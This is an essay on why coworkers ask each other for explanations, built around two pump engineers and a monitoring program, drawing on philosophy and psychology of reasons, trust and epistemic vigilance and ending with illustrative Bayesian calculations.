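# Why collaborators ask each other for explanations, and whether machines can be held to the same standard

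## What is one collaborator asking when they ask another "why"?

People who work together often explain their decisions to each other, usually because somebody asked. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied what such explanations consist of and what they do for the person who hears them. According to one account, asking a colleague "why" lets us find out whether their beliefs are sound enough for us to go on working together. This account also matters for programs, which now make or recommend decisions that people used to make for each other, because people ask "why" about those decisions too.

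Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, maintain the pumps at a waterworks. One morning Ben says he wants to shut down pump 7. Ana walked past it an hour ago, and it looked and sounded fine. Shutting it down would also put more load on the other pumps and lower the water pressure in the houses on the hill, so she asks him why. Some months later the waterworks installs a monitoring program that reads the sensors on every pump, and one morning the program recommends shutting down pump 7. The pump again looks fine to Ana, and she has the same question.

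### What counts as an answer

An explanation is an answer to a why-question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, takes this definition from several earlier writers. It is narrower than everyday usage, in which we can also explain what a remark meant. A why-question always presupposes something. Ana takes for granted that Ben wants to shut the pump down, and asks why he does.

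Most of the writers in Miller's survey think that a why-question also contains a comparison, often unspoken, between what happened and something that didn't. The philosopher Lipton calls the first the fact and the second the foil. Ana might want to know why Ben would shut down pump 7 rather than leave it running, why pump 7 rather than pump 4, or why today rather than at the spring overhaul. "The bearing is running hot" answers the first question, but not the second if the bearing in pump 4 is just as hot. In Miller's own example, a woman opens a door because she is hot. That explanation satisfies a listener who expected the door to stay shut, but not one who wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

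Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, deny that every why-question has a foil. They say people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Ana's question is contrastive on either view, because Ben's plan surprised her. She expected a pump in that condition to stay on, and that is her foil. Her question therefore gives Ben some idea of where her picture of the pump differs from his.

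### Causes and reasons

"Why" is also ambiguous between what Dennett, cited in Miller's survey, calls "how come?" and "what for?". Why planets are spherical is a "how come?" question, answered by physics, since nobody made them spherical for a purpose. Why ball bearings are spherical can be a "what for?" question, answered by what their designers wanted them to do. We can sensibly ask either kind of question about Ben.

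A *causal explanation* cites whatever produced the decision, whether or not the person who made it knows the cause. Suppose a pump of the same make as pump 7 burst last winter while Ben was on duty, and he has been uneasy about that make ever since. If he would have let pump 7 run had the other pump not burst, then the burst is part of a true causal explanation of his decision, though Ben may be unable to give that explanation.

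A *reason-giving explanation* answers "why did you do that?" with the beliefs and aims the agent acted on. Ben gives one if he says that the bearing is hot, that hot bearings of this type seize, and that he wants to save the shaft.

The two kinds of explanation can overlap. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reasons we act on are causes of our actions. An important step in his argument was the case of someone who has two reasons to do something but acts on only one. Ben may know that the bearing is hot and that a shutdown would get him out of the night shift. If he wants to stop the pump only to avoid the night shift, "the bearing is hot" is true and a good reason to stop it, but it is a false answer to why Ben wants to stop it.

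Philosophers distinguish between *normative* and *motivating* reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines a normative reason as a consideration that favours an action, and a motivating reason as one for which somebody acts. The same consideration can be both. If a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce childhood obesity, the reason that favours the tax is also the reason she acts on. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be why she introduced it.

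Ben may be acting on the fact that the bearing is hot, in which case his motivating reason is also a normative one. He may instead be thinking of the repair fee, because his brother-in-law has the contract. The pump may still need to stop in that case, but Ana would be unwise to rely on Ben's judgement about the next one. Or Ben may sincerely say that the bearing is hot but be wrong because his thermometer is broken.

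The broken thermometer is harder to classify, because Ben acted on a false reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of case using Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains his act. The encyclopedia therefore adds a third kind of reason, the *explanatory* reason, which accounts for an action but need not favour the action or be what the agent had in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be a reason. Some call it a merely apparent reason, while others hold that a false proposition is still the reason the person acted on. For Ana, the label matters less than learning that Ben reasoned well from a bad reading and needs a new thermometer.

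Finally, Miller uses "justification" to mean an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. After Ana asks, Ben could open the manual and find that pump 7 is overdue for service. That would justify the shutdown, even though he had not thought of it before. If Ana only wants to know whether the pump should stop this morning, the manual is enough.

It is not enough if she also wants to know how far to go along with Ben's decisions next week. Ben bases his decisions about pumps on a *belief system*, a connected set of beliefs and rules of inference about what temperature is normal, which noises matter and how soon a warm bearing fails. If one of those rules is wrong, he will repeat the mistake at pump 3. When Ana uses his explanation to judge that system, and not only the decision about pump 7, the explanation has an *assessment function*.

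### Trust and reliance

Ana has a stake in Ben's belief system because she cannot inspect every pump herself and relies on him. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, so she relies on the pressure gauge as well. Trust seems to involve more, and discussions of what it adds usually start with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier recalls that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them. Reliance can also continue after trust ends. In Baier's example, people go on buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have to eat.

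Baier thinks the missing element is good will. To trust someone is to accept that they could harm you or something you care about, while being confident that they won't. She suggests thinking of trust as entrusting, where one person leaves another in charge of something valued, with some freedom to decide how to look after it. This fits the waterworks fairly well, since Ana leaves Ben in charge of half the pumps and lets him use his judgement. But the freedom has limits. Baier's example is a babysitter who, with good intentions, paints the nursery purple, and so takes charge of more than the parents handed over.

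Later writers have mostly kept Baier's contrast but stopped explaining it by good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, and we often seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything in particular towards us. Margaret Urban Walker instead distinguishes two senses of "expect". We may expect *that* a person will do something, which is a prediction, or expect it *of* them, which means we think they ought to do it and hold them responsible if they don't. On her view, trust involves the second kind of expectation, and the trusted person's motive can be almost anything, including pride in the job or fear of a penalty.

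Walker's version suits colleagues, who need not like each other. *Trust* here means relying on an agent whom one also holds answerable, so that failure can count as letting one down. "Letting down" fits most failures at work better than "betrayal" does. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote of trust being "betrayed, or at least let down", and that most of the later literature drops the milder phrase. If Ben carelessly misreads a thermometer, Ana can fairly hold it against him without calling it a betrayal.

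Philosophers have not settled on a theory of trust, and one dissenting view bears directly on Ana's question. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one form of trust does not require the trusted thing to be an agent. Climbers trust a rope, and walkers trust the ground, when they stop thinking about whether it is reliable and get on with what they are doing. To trust in this sense is to be generally disposed not to ask. Nguyen presents this as a second form of trust, alongside the kind we have in people, and allows that someone who trusts may still ask now and then.

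If trust means holding Ben answerable, then asking him for his reasons is an ordinary part of trusting him. If trust means an unquestioning attitude, Ana can ask him once and still trust him, but if she feels the need to ask every morning, she has stopped trusting him, however much she still relies on him. She could trust the monitoring program in this second sense, as a climber trusts a rope. Whether she could trust it in the first sense depends on whether anything would count as the program answering for a mistake.

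### Collaborators and decision subjects

Ana and a family on the hill both have an interest in pump 7. When it stops, the family's shower slows to a trickle. The family are *decision subjects*, meaning that other people make decisions about them or their affairs. A *collaborator* helps make those decisions. Both may ask why in the same words but need different things from the answer.

The family may want to know whether the waterworks treated them fairly, why their street and not the next one, how long it will last, and how to complain. A reply about bearing temperatures helps them very little. They may never deal with Ben again, so they don't need to know how he generally thinks about pumps. Ana does, because she will be making decisions with him tomorrow. She also knows enough about bearings to check what he says, and she can still change the outcome by talking him out of it or offering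 to take a second reading.

One person can be both a collaborator and the subject of a decision. Ana might live on the hill, for example, and a patient who chooses a treatment with her doctor is collaborating on a decision about her own body. But an explanation that serves one role well can serve the other badly, and even if decision subjects are owed an explanation, it does not follow that collaborators need one. The account examined here is about collaborators.

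### The account in four claims

Stated in full, the account makes four claims.

1. People ask for explanations partly in order to assess the other person's belief system.
2. Explanations can serve that purpose.
3. Continued cooperation depends on the result of the assessment.
4. The same standard can sensibly be applied to machines.

Claim 1 includes "partly" because people also ask why for other reasons, such as to satisfy curiosity or assign blame. The claim is about motives, so it could be true even if asking is mostly a waste of time.

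Claim 2 is about whether they are. It starts from the general point that people convey information about themselves when they speak. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) makes this point about explanation in particular, including that people who explain something convey how reliable they are as a source. But a listener has assessed the speaker's belief system only if their impression of the speaker is reasonably accurate and concerns how the speaker thinks, not just how confident or fluent they sound.

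"Depends" in claim 3 can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, Ana will stop working with Ben, or ought to, if he cannot give a satisfactory answer. On the weak reading, a bad answer counts against him, but she weighs it with everything else she knows. The claim also does not distinguish what colleagues do from what they would be wise to do, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

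Claim 4 could be wrong in two ways. Asking a program for its reasons might make no sense if the program has no beliefs or aims for an explanation to cite. Or asking might make sense but be pointless if Ana can learn all she needs from the program's *track record*, the observed share of its past decisions that turned out right.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Ana may ask Ben why in order to judge his beliefs (claim 1) but learn nothing about them, because he thought of the reason he gives only afterwards (so claim 2 fails). His answer may clearly show that he misunderstands bearings (claim 2), but she may carry on as before, because the rota gives her no other partner or because his shutdowns have nearly always proved right (so claim 3 fails). And their cooperation may depend on the answers they give each other (claim 3), even though Ana would do better to test the program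 on the wall than to question it.

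## Why do people ask for explanations?

Ana could have several motives for asking Ben why he wants to stop pump 7, and she might not know which of them led her to ask. Claim 1 is that people ask partly to assess each other's belief systems. Psychologists have proposed other motives too, and each leads to predictions about whom people question and when.

### Surprise

Most accounts start from surprise. Miller cites research suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. He also cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people do this because they want a stable model of a person or thing so that they can predict and control it. An explanation would help Ana predict what Ben will do with the next pump.

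The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller calls perhaps the most complete discussion of everyday explanations of social behaviour, thinks people ask for explanations for two reasons. One is to find meaning by resolving contradictions among their beliefs. Ana believes that pump 7 is fine, that Ben knows about pumps and that he wants to stop this one. Those beliefs seem to conflict, so she asks him why. The other reason is to manage social interaction, either by creating shared understanding or by changing someone's beliefs, impressions, emotions or actions. Ana might ask Ben "why?" in front of their supervisor so that everyone knows she objected. She could do that without being puzzled, so Malle's second reason predicts some questions that surprise does not.

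The computer scientists Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati begin *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) with how people explain things to each other. They think we ask for an explanation when someone's behaviour doesn't fit our model of that person, even if the behaviour is good. For example, we would want an explanation for an excellent chess move by a toddler, but not for the same move by a grandmaster.

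Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to ask for fewer explanations over time, for two reasons. As collaborators' models of each other improve, fewer decisions surprise them, until they can work together almost without words. Trust also matters, because we may put off asking for an explanation even when we can't make sense of what someone did. The paper presents both points as observations about everyday life and gives no data for them.

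The two effects look the same to an observer. After ten years with Ben, Ana may say nothing when he stops a healthy-looking pump because she has guessed what he noticed. Or she may have no idea what he noticed, and say nothing because he is usually right and she trusts him.

### Learning, blame and examination

Drawing on the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, Miller takes the main function of explanation to be learning. Lombrozo argues that explanations help people learn in ways that a list of causes does not. For example, people find an explanation more believable if it cites fewer causes or accounts for several observations, but they don't judge plain causal statements that way. Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld also argue that trying to explain something can improve your understanding of it even if your explanation is wrong. If so, the person who answers may learn as much as the person who asks,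 and Ana might ask an apprentice "why?" mainly for the apprentice's benefit.

According to Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, explanations also serve to persuade and to assign blame. These motives lead to different questions. If Ana wants to learn, she would probably ask people who know more than she does, about decisions she will soon have to make herself. If she wants to assign blame, she would probably ask whoever was responsible, after something has gone wrong.

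Miller also mentions examination, but sets it aside because he is interested in everyday explanations. A teacher who asks a student to explain photosynthesis already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student knows. So people sometimes ask for an explanation purely to assess the person giving it. But students in an exam know they are being tested, and the teacher has a marking scheme. According to Claim 1, colleagues do something similar, but with other motives mixed in and without announcing it.

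### How we check what people tell us

The fullest case for this view starts with the more general problem of how people can safely believe what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which means guarding against misinformation from others. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we might benefit from relying on their competence even blindly. The greater danger is that their interests differ from ours. A listener usually wants the truth, but a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a falsehood may do that just as well.

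Sperber and colleagues say that speakers usually gain nothing by misleading their listeners when they are coordinating joint action. As long as Ana and Ben both want the pumps to run, she has less reason to suspect him of lying than a customer has to suspect a salesman, and she should mostly be vigilant about his competence. She would have more reason to question his honesty if his brother-in-law had the repair contract.

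When Ben says that pump 7 should stop, Ana first has to understand him. According to Sperber and colleagues, she interprets his words as if she were going to accept them, to find out what they would mean for her if they were true. This trust is tentative, and his words also prompt her to check both Ben as a source and what he said.

Checking the source means asking whether the speaker is competent on this topic and well disposed towards this listener. Both can vary with the circumstances. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking such differences takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked, and asked how trustworthy each person was. The two sets of judgements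 correlated at 0.73. This shows that a glance is enough to form an impression, but not that the impression is right. Watching someone closely doesn't help much either, since even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

Checking the content means asking whether the claim is believable regardless of who makes it. A few claims can be judged on their own, such as a logical proof, or "I am mute" said aloud. Listeners have to compare most others with what they already believe. Comparing a claim with all of their beliefs would take far too long, so Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners use the small set they have already called to mind to understand it.

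If a claim contradicts one of our beliefs, our response depends on how confident we are in the speaker and in the belief. We don't believe a drunk in the street who says there is a white elephant round the corner. But when Gil says he is 29, we drop our guess that he was in his early twenties. It is harder when we are confident in both the speaker and our own belief, because we have to give up some confidence in one or the other and it isn't obvious which.

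Ana faces the hard case, so she has good reason to ask. Suppose Ben answers that the bearing is at 95 degrees. She can measure the temperature herself, and if she agrees that bearings of this type seize when they get that hot, she can accept his conclusion without taking his word for it. Speakers often give reasons for this purpose. When they expect a listener to doubt a claim, they show that it follows from things the listener already believes or will accept.

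Suppose Ben answers that pumps need a rest after a full moon. Ana will keep her belief about pump 7 and think less of Ben. As Sperber and colleagues remark in passing, listeners can learn about a speaker, including what the speaker believes, even from a statement they reject. The assessment function depends on this. A single answer can help Ana judge both the pump and Ben.

But she may only want one of these. A good argument lets her agree to the shutdown without forming a view of Ben, much as we can accept a proof from a stranger. So epistemic vigilance would explain many why-questions even if people never assessed each other's belief systems. To support claim 1, we also need reason to think that askers care about the person as well as the conclusion.

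### Reasons and reputations

In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) think that the human ability to produce and evaluate reasons evolved mainly for social purposes. One purpose is argument, in which speakers try to convince listeners who don't trust them enough to take their word. The other is justification, which is the one that bears on claim 1.

Humans cooperate a great deal with people who aren't their relatives. Mercier and Sperber argue that this cooperation couldn't last unless people judged each other's competence and fairness. They can judge by behaviour, but each observer sees only some of it and can interpret it in several ways. Ben's shutdown of a healthy-looking pump could be a sign of expertise or of laziness. People therefore rely heavily on what others say about a person, which forms that person's reputation. Since a bad reputation does harm, people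 have an incentive to justify themselves. Observers have an incentive to evaluate those justifications, and sometimes to challenge them, because they could be harmed by choosing a bad partner.

*The Function of Reason* (Sperber, 2017), a talk on the same theory, adds that when we justify an action, we want other people to conclude that our reasons were good and that they can count on us to reason equally well next time. This is very close to claim 1, but from the explainer's side. Stone's sympathetic 2022 review, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, quotes the book's claim that both giving reasons and reacting to them are "first and foremost, a way to establish reputations and coordinate expectations".

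Mercier and Sperber also expect people to produce reasons that favour their own side without examining them very hard, but to be more demanding and less biased when they evaluate other people's reasons. They also expect a speaker's first reason to be banal in many cases, because waiting for an objection takes less effort than anticipating every one. Ben might begin with "it doesn't sound right". Ana will learn more from his answer when she replies that it sounded fine an hour ago. If she is trying to assess how he thinks, she has good reason to ask more than one question.

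So Ben and Ana may also want different things from the same explanation. Ben wants her to agree to the shutdown and keep thinking well of him. Ana wants to understand what is wrong with the pump, and perhaps how far she can rely on him. The reason most likely to convince her may not be the one he acted on. He has some incentive to give the real reason, since a true story is generally easier to keep up than a false one, and a lie could damage his reputation if she found out. But these are reasons to avoid getting caught, and he could still talk only about the bearing and leave out the night shift.

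The mismatch can also start with Ana. If she asks "why?" to complain and Ben thinks she is curious, he may give her a long, accurate lecture on bearings that doesn't settle her complaint.

### Objections to the evolutionary story

When Mercier and Sperber first published their theory, which then covered only argument, many readers took it to mean that reasoning is a tool for manipulating people. If that were right, Ana would be foolish to judge Ben by his reasons. Sperber replies that this makes no evolutionary sense, because both sides must gain from the exchange. If speakers evolved to manipulate listeners, listeners would probably evolve defences, and they would stop listening if arguments brought them no benefit. His reply seems right about the long run, but it allows for a good deal of manipulation on particular occasions.

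Other philosophers and psychologists doubt that people are as vigilant as the theory requires. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, thought that God had given us a disposition to believe what we are told. Tyler Burge has argued more recently that we are entitled to accept what others tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to. Burge's claim is normative, but the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested a psychological claim, that people accept statements automatically and reject them only afterwards, if at all. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true.

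Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody in that experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise when to doubt if they weren't already watching for such occasions. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other people not to bump into us but still pay some attention to where they are going.

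The experiments support their side when people have something at stake, as Ana does. Either way, this dispute matters less for why-questions than for beliefs that people accept silently. Even if Ana trusts Ben by default, his plan has given her a reason to stop and ask.

A third objection comes from the traditional view of reasoning, that it evolved to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions on their own. Mercier and Sperber think this view doesn't explain why other species haven't evolved such a useful ability, or why it goes wrong as often as it does. People reason with a strong bias towards what they already believe, for example. Defenders of the traditional view can blame the bias on limited mental capacity or wishful thinking. Sperber and colleagues reply that the bias seems to appear in reasoning but not in intuitive judgement, and that attempts to correct its supposed causes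 have made little or no difference. Mercier and Sperber add that people reason much better together than alone, at least in small groups whose members disagree but share some incentives. They cite improvements on problems ranging from logic puzzles to medical decisions.

These findings are good evidence about how people reason now, but weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. People might do well in group discussions simply because they have argued with others all their lives. Mercier and Sperber report that the pattern largely holds across cultures, which suggests that it isn't just a local habit, but children everywhere presumably get practice at arguing. In the 2010 paper, Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

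The evidence from group discussion also supports the argumentative function more directly than the justificatory one. Mercier and Sperber do mention that people without a strong intuition tend to choose whichever option is easiest to justify, even if it isn't the best. This suggests that people expect someone to ask them why, but it isn't evidence of what that person does with the answer.

Claim 1 doesn't depend on the evolutionary story, because people's motives for using an ability can differ from the function that explains why it evolved. People usually eat because they are hungry, for example, not in order to survive. Whether reasoning evolved for judging partners or for solitary thinking, Ana might use it to judge Ben or only because she is curious about the pump.

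### Telling the motives apart

Evidence about people's motives has to come from what they ask. People who want to assess a colleague, learn from him or blame him will all ask about surprising decisions, so their surprise isn't enough to identify the motive. But people with different motives would differ in whom they ask, what they say next and when they stop asking.

| Motive | Whom people ask | When they ask | Likely follow-up | When they stop |
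|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Partners they will depend on, especially new ones | When a decision casts doubt on the partner's judgement, even if no harm has resulted | "Would you do the same with pump 3?" | When they have made up their mind about the partner |
| Curiosity | Anyone who might know | When something seems odd, even if nothing depends on it | Whatever interests them next | When the puzzle is solved |
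| Learning | People who know more than they do | Before they have to make a similar decision | "How can you tell that it's too hot?" | When they can do it themselves |
| Blame | Whoever was responsible | After harm or a broken rule | "Didn't you check first?" | When they have settled who was at fault |

Trust is especially useful for distinguishing assessment from learning as reasons to ask for explanations. As Ana comes to trust Ben, she should ask him for fewer explanations if she is assessing him, but she may well ask for more if she is learning from him, because his answers are now more valuable to her.

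In *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, Bolden and Robinson (2011) studied real why-questions, such as "Why did you do that?", using conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to each other. They call these questions "Janus-faced". Someone who asks why signals that they don't know something and that the other person may be able to tell them, but also that the event doesn't accord with common sense and is therefore inappropriate or unwarranted. People often ask such questions when complaining, criticising or blaming.

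This evidence counts against the idea that people ask "why?" only out of curiosity or to learn, because the asker has often begun to judge the decision before hearing an answer. But the evidence fits blame at least as well as assessment, since both involve a critical view of what somebody did. Assessment in the sense of claim 1 also requires judging the beliefs and rules behind the decision, and a critical tone doesn't show that the asker is doing that.

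The prediction about trust also becomes less reliable if "why?" can sound like an accusation. Ana may keep quiet to avoid offending Ben, particularly when she hardly knows him or when he is her boss. She might then ask more often as they become friends, even though she doubts him less. If we only counted her questions, we could wrongly conclude that she trusted him more before they were friends.

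*Explain with, rather than explain to* (2024) gives clearer evidence that learning is one motive for asking questions. It studied 20 conversations in which one adult explained unfamiliar objects to another. The listeners asked several types of question, especially about the names of the objects and facts about them. Those who asked for the names tended to remember them better afterwards, though people who were keener to remember the names may also have been more likely to ask for them. The study was unlikely to detect assessment as a motive, because the conversations were about objects rather than anything the explainer had decided, so the listeners had little reason to assess anyone's judgement.

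Children start to assess their sources early. According to the studies that Sperber and colleagues review, two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and seem benevolent, and by the age of four children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Sperber and colleagues think that these abilities overlap with those we use to choose partners for cooperation. These findings make it more plausible that Ana is assessing Ben, but they don't show whether she asks "why?" in order to do so. The children judged informants mostly by their past accuracy, their character and their access to information, and Ana could likewise just keep count of how often Ben turns out to be right.

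The evidence therefore supports the parts of claim 1 better than the whole claim. People assess each other as sources of information, and their why-questions often imply a judgement of what the other person did. It is reasonable to infer from this that people ask why in order to judge the beliefs behind a decision, but none of these studies observed this directly.

A more direct test would follow pairs of new colleagues for several months. Whenever one made a decision that surprised the other, the researchers would record whether the other asked about it and what they asked next. They would also separately measure how much each trusted the other, how well each could predict the other's decisions and how comfortable each felt asking. Suppose people asked less as their trust grew, even about decisions that still surprised them and that they felt free to question. Suppose also that their earlier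 follow-up questions had been about what the colleague would do in other cases. Assessment would explain that pattern more easily than curiosity, learning or blame would.

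## How can an explanation show whether someone's beliefs are sound?

When Ben stops pump 7, Ana learns what he concluded about one pump on one morning, but many different beliefs could have led him there. To use invented temperatures, he might think that bearings of this type seize above 90 degrees, or above 60. If the bearing in pump 7 is at 95, he will stop the pump either way, so Ana can't tell which rule he follows by watching him. She would have to wait for a bearing between 60 and 90 degrees to find out.

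Ana could instead ask Ben to explain his decision. His answer, "It's at 95, and these seize above 60", contains a fact about pump 7 and a rule about every pump of that type. From the rule, she can also predict what Ben will do tomorrow if the bearing in pump 3 reaches 70. This is the main reason to believe claim 2, that explanations can help people assess each other's belief systems. Ben's decision is only one result of his belief system, but his explanation states some of the beliefs and rules that produced it and will produce others. Ana can also check the fact and the rule separately. This assumes that Ben reports the beliefs he acted on, which people can fail to do without lying.

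We can often work out some of a person's beliefs by watching them. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. After each animation, the participants ranked three statements about what the player believed. A computer model predicted these rankings well when it scored each belief by how far that belief would have caused the player's moves (a correlation of 0.81), and poorly when it considered only how likely the player was to hold the belief (0.36). So people tend to attribute the beliefs that would account for what someone did. For Ben, that is presumably the belief that something is wrong with pump 7.

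But the participants knew what the player was trying to reach, and the statements were about simple facts, such as which key was in which box. Ana also wants to know Ben's rules, and a single action usually fits too many possible rules to show which ones he follows.

### Luck, a false reading and a bad rule

Even if pump 7 does need to stop, Ben could have been right by luck. If he says that pumps always fail in threes and that two have failed this month, his reason has nothing to do with the bearing. Ana should stop the pump if her own thermometer shows that the bearing is too hot, but she has no reason to expect Ben to be right next time.

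Now suppose the pump is fine and Ben is wrong. He might say that the bearing is at 95 degrees and that these bearings seize above 90. Ana measures it and gets 65. Ben's rule is correct, but his thermometer is broken. He will make the same mistake wherever he uses that thermometer, until he replaces it.

Or he might say that the bearing is at 65 degrees and that these bearings seize above 60. This time his reading is correct but his rule is wrong. A new thermometer won't help, and he will keep stopping healthy pumps until somebody corrects the rule. Ben makes the same wrong decision in both cases, so Ana needs his explanation to know whether to buy him a thermometer or teach him about bearings.

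If Ben doesn't explain, Ana has to guess, and research on how people resolve contradictions suggests that she might question a general rule rather than a particular fact. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, asked 62 people to explain contradictions. Each problem contained at least one general rule, a fact about a particular case, and an observation that contradicted what followed from them. One rule was that people find it difficult to concentrate when they are worried. Of the explanations the researchers could classify, 83% changed or rejected a rule, often by suggesting an exception, such as people who cope well with worry, and 17% rejected the fact.

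Those participants were reasoning about everyday generalisations, which obviously have exceptions, and they weren't diagnosing anyone else's mistake. But if Ana reasons about Ben in the same way, she will tend to blame his rule when the fault is in his thermometer. If she shows him a pump that ran without trouble at what he thought was 95 degrees, he too may decide that the pump is an exception to his rule and keep trusting his thermometer.

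One answer won't reveal everything Ben believes about pumps. His rule about 90 degrees might be right for one kind of grease and wrong for another, and he might not mention grease unless Ana does. She can find out more by asking about cases that haven't come up, such as what he would do if the bearing were at 70, or if it had been at 95 for years. This lets her test his rules without waiting for a hot bearing, and notice if two answers contradict.

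### How much one explanation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the confidence we should have in a hypothesis after seeing new evidence. We can use it to compare what Ana learns from Ben's decisions with what she learns from his explanations. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Suppose Ben makes the right decision about pumps 90% of the time if his beliefs about them are sound. If his beliefs are unsound, he is still right 60% of the time, because many decisions about pumps are easy. Ana starts out 70% confident that his beliefs are sound.

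Ben then makes a decision that turns out to be right. The probability that he is sound and decides rightly is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The probability that he is unsound and decides rightly is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. One of these has happened, so Ana's confidence that he is sound should now be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18), or about 0.78.

Suppose instead that Ana hasn't yet seen how the decision turned out, but has asked Ben to explain it. If his beliefs are sound, he has an 80% chance of giving an explanation she judges good. If they are unsound, the chance is 20%. A good explanation raises her confidence that his beliefs are sound from 0.70 to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. A bad one lowers it to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37.

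The strength of each piece of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if Ben is sound divided by its probability if he is unsound.

| What Ana observes | Probability if Ben is sound | Probability if he is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence, starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right decision | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| A wrong decision | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
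| A good explanation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.90 |
| A bad explanation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| A good explanation, if an unsound Ben is just as fluent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 |

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that Ben is sound by its likelihood ratio. A good explanation multiplies them by 4 and a right decision by 1.5, so one good explanation shifts the odds as much as about 3.4 right decisions (ln 4 / ln 1.5). Ana can also get the explanation this morning, but she might wait weeks to see how three or four decisions turn out.

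But Ana learns exactly as much from a wrong decision as from a bad explanation. With these numbers, explanations are better evidence than successes because Ben usually succeeds even if his beliefs are unsound. If he often makes mistakes and Ana finds out about them, she will soon learn that something is wrong without asking him anything, though she may not learn what.

The value of a good explanation also depends heavily on how well an unsound Ben can talk. If he is fluent enough to give a good explanation 80% of the time, as a sound Ben would, Ana learns nothing from hearing one. Once he can give one even 53% of the time, a good explanation is no stronger evidence that he is sound than one right decision.

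The opposite problem arises if Ben understands pumps but is bad at explaining himself. Suppose he would explain himself well 40% of the time if his beliefs were sound and 20% of the time if they were unsound. A bad explanation should then lower Ana's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.64. If she treats him as though he were articulate, she will lower it to 0.37 and underrate him.

Ana also shouldn't multiply the odds by 4 every time Ben explains something. If he gives her the same account of hot bearings on four mornings, she learns very little from the last three. Explanations keep adding evidence only if they reveal new parts of what he believes.

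The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 depend on Ana as well as Ben, because she judges whether the explanation is good, and she can check only what she at least partly understands. On her first day at the waterworks, she would have found "these seize above 60" as plausible as "these seize above 90", so a sound Ben and an unsound one would have satisfied her equally often. She could then have learned nothing about his soundness from his explanations, however honest he was.

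She doesn't need to know as much as Ben, though. If his explanation covers bearings, which she knows about, and motor windings, which she doesn't, she can check the part about bearings and guess that he is about as careful with the rest. That guess is reasonable if people who are right about bearings tend to be right about windings too. It would be much less reasonable if Ben had learned about bearings from a manual and windings from his uncle.

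### Judging the speaker and the claim together

Ana may never find out whether some of Ben's decisions were right. Once he has stopped pump 7, for example, she may not be able to tell whether it would have seized. She can still compare what he says with what she already believes, and philosophers have built formal models of how to do this. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The listener doesn't know which kind of source she has, so each report should change both her confidence in the claim and her confidence in the source.

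Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that pump 7 is failing and a 70% chance that Ben is reliable in this strict sense. Ben says the pump is failing. If he is reliable, he would say so only if it were true, so the probability that he is reliable and says it is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. If he is unreliable, he is in effect tossing a coin, so the probability that he is unreliable and says it is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Ana's confidence that Ben is reliable should fall from 0.70 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.15), or 0.48, while her confidence that the pump is failing should rise from 0.20 to 0.59. Both changes make sense because a surprising claim from a fairly trustworthy person is evidence for the claim and also evidence against the person's reliability.

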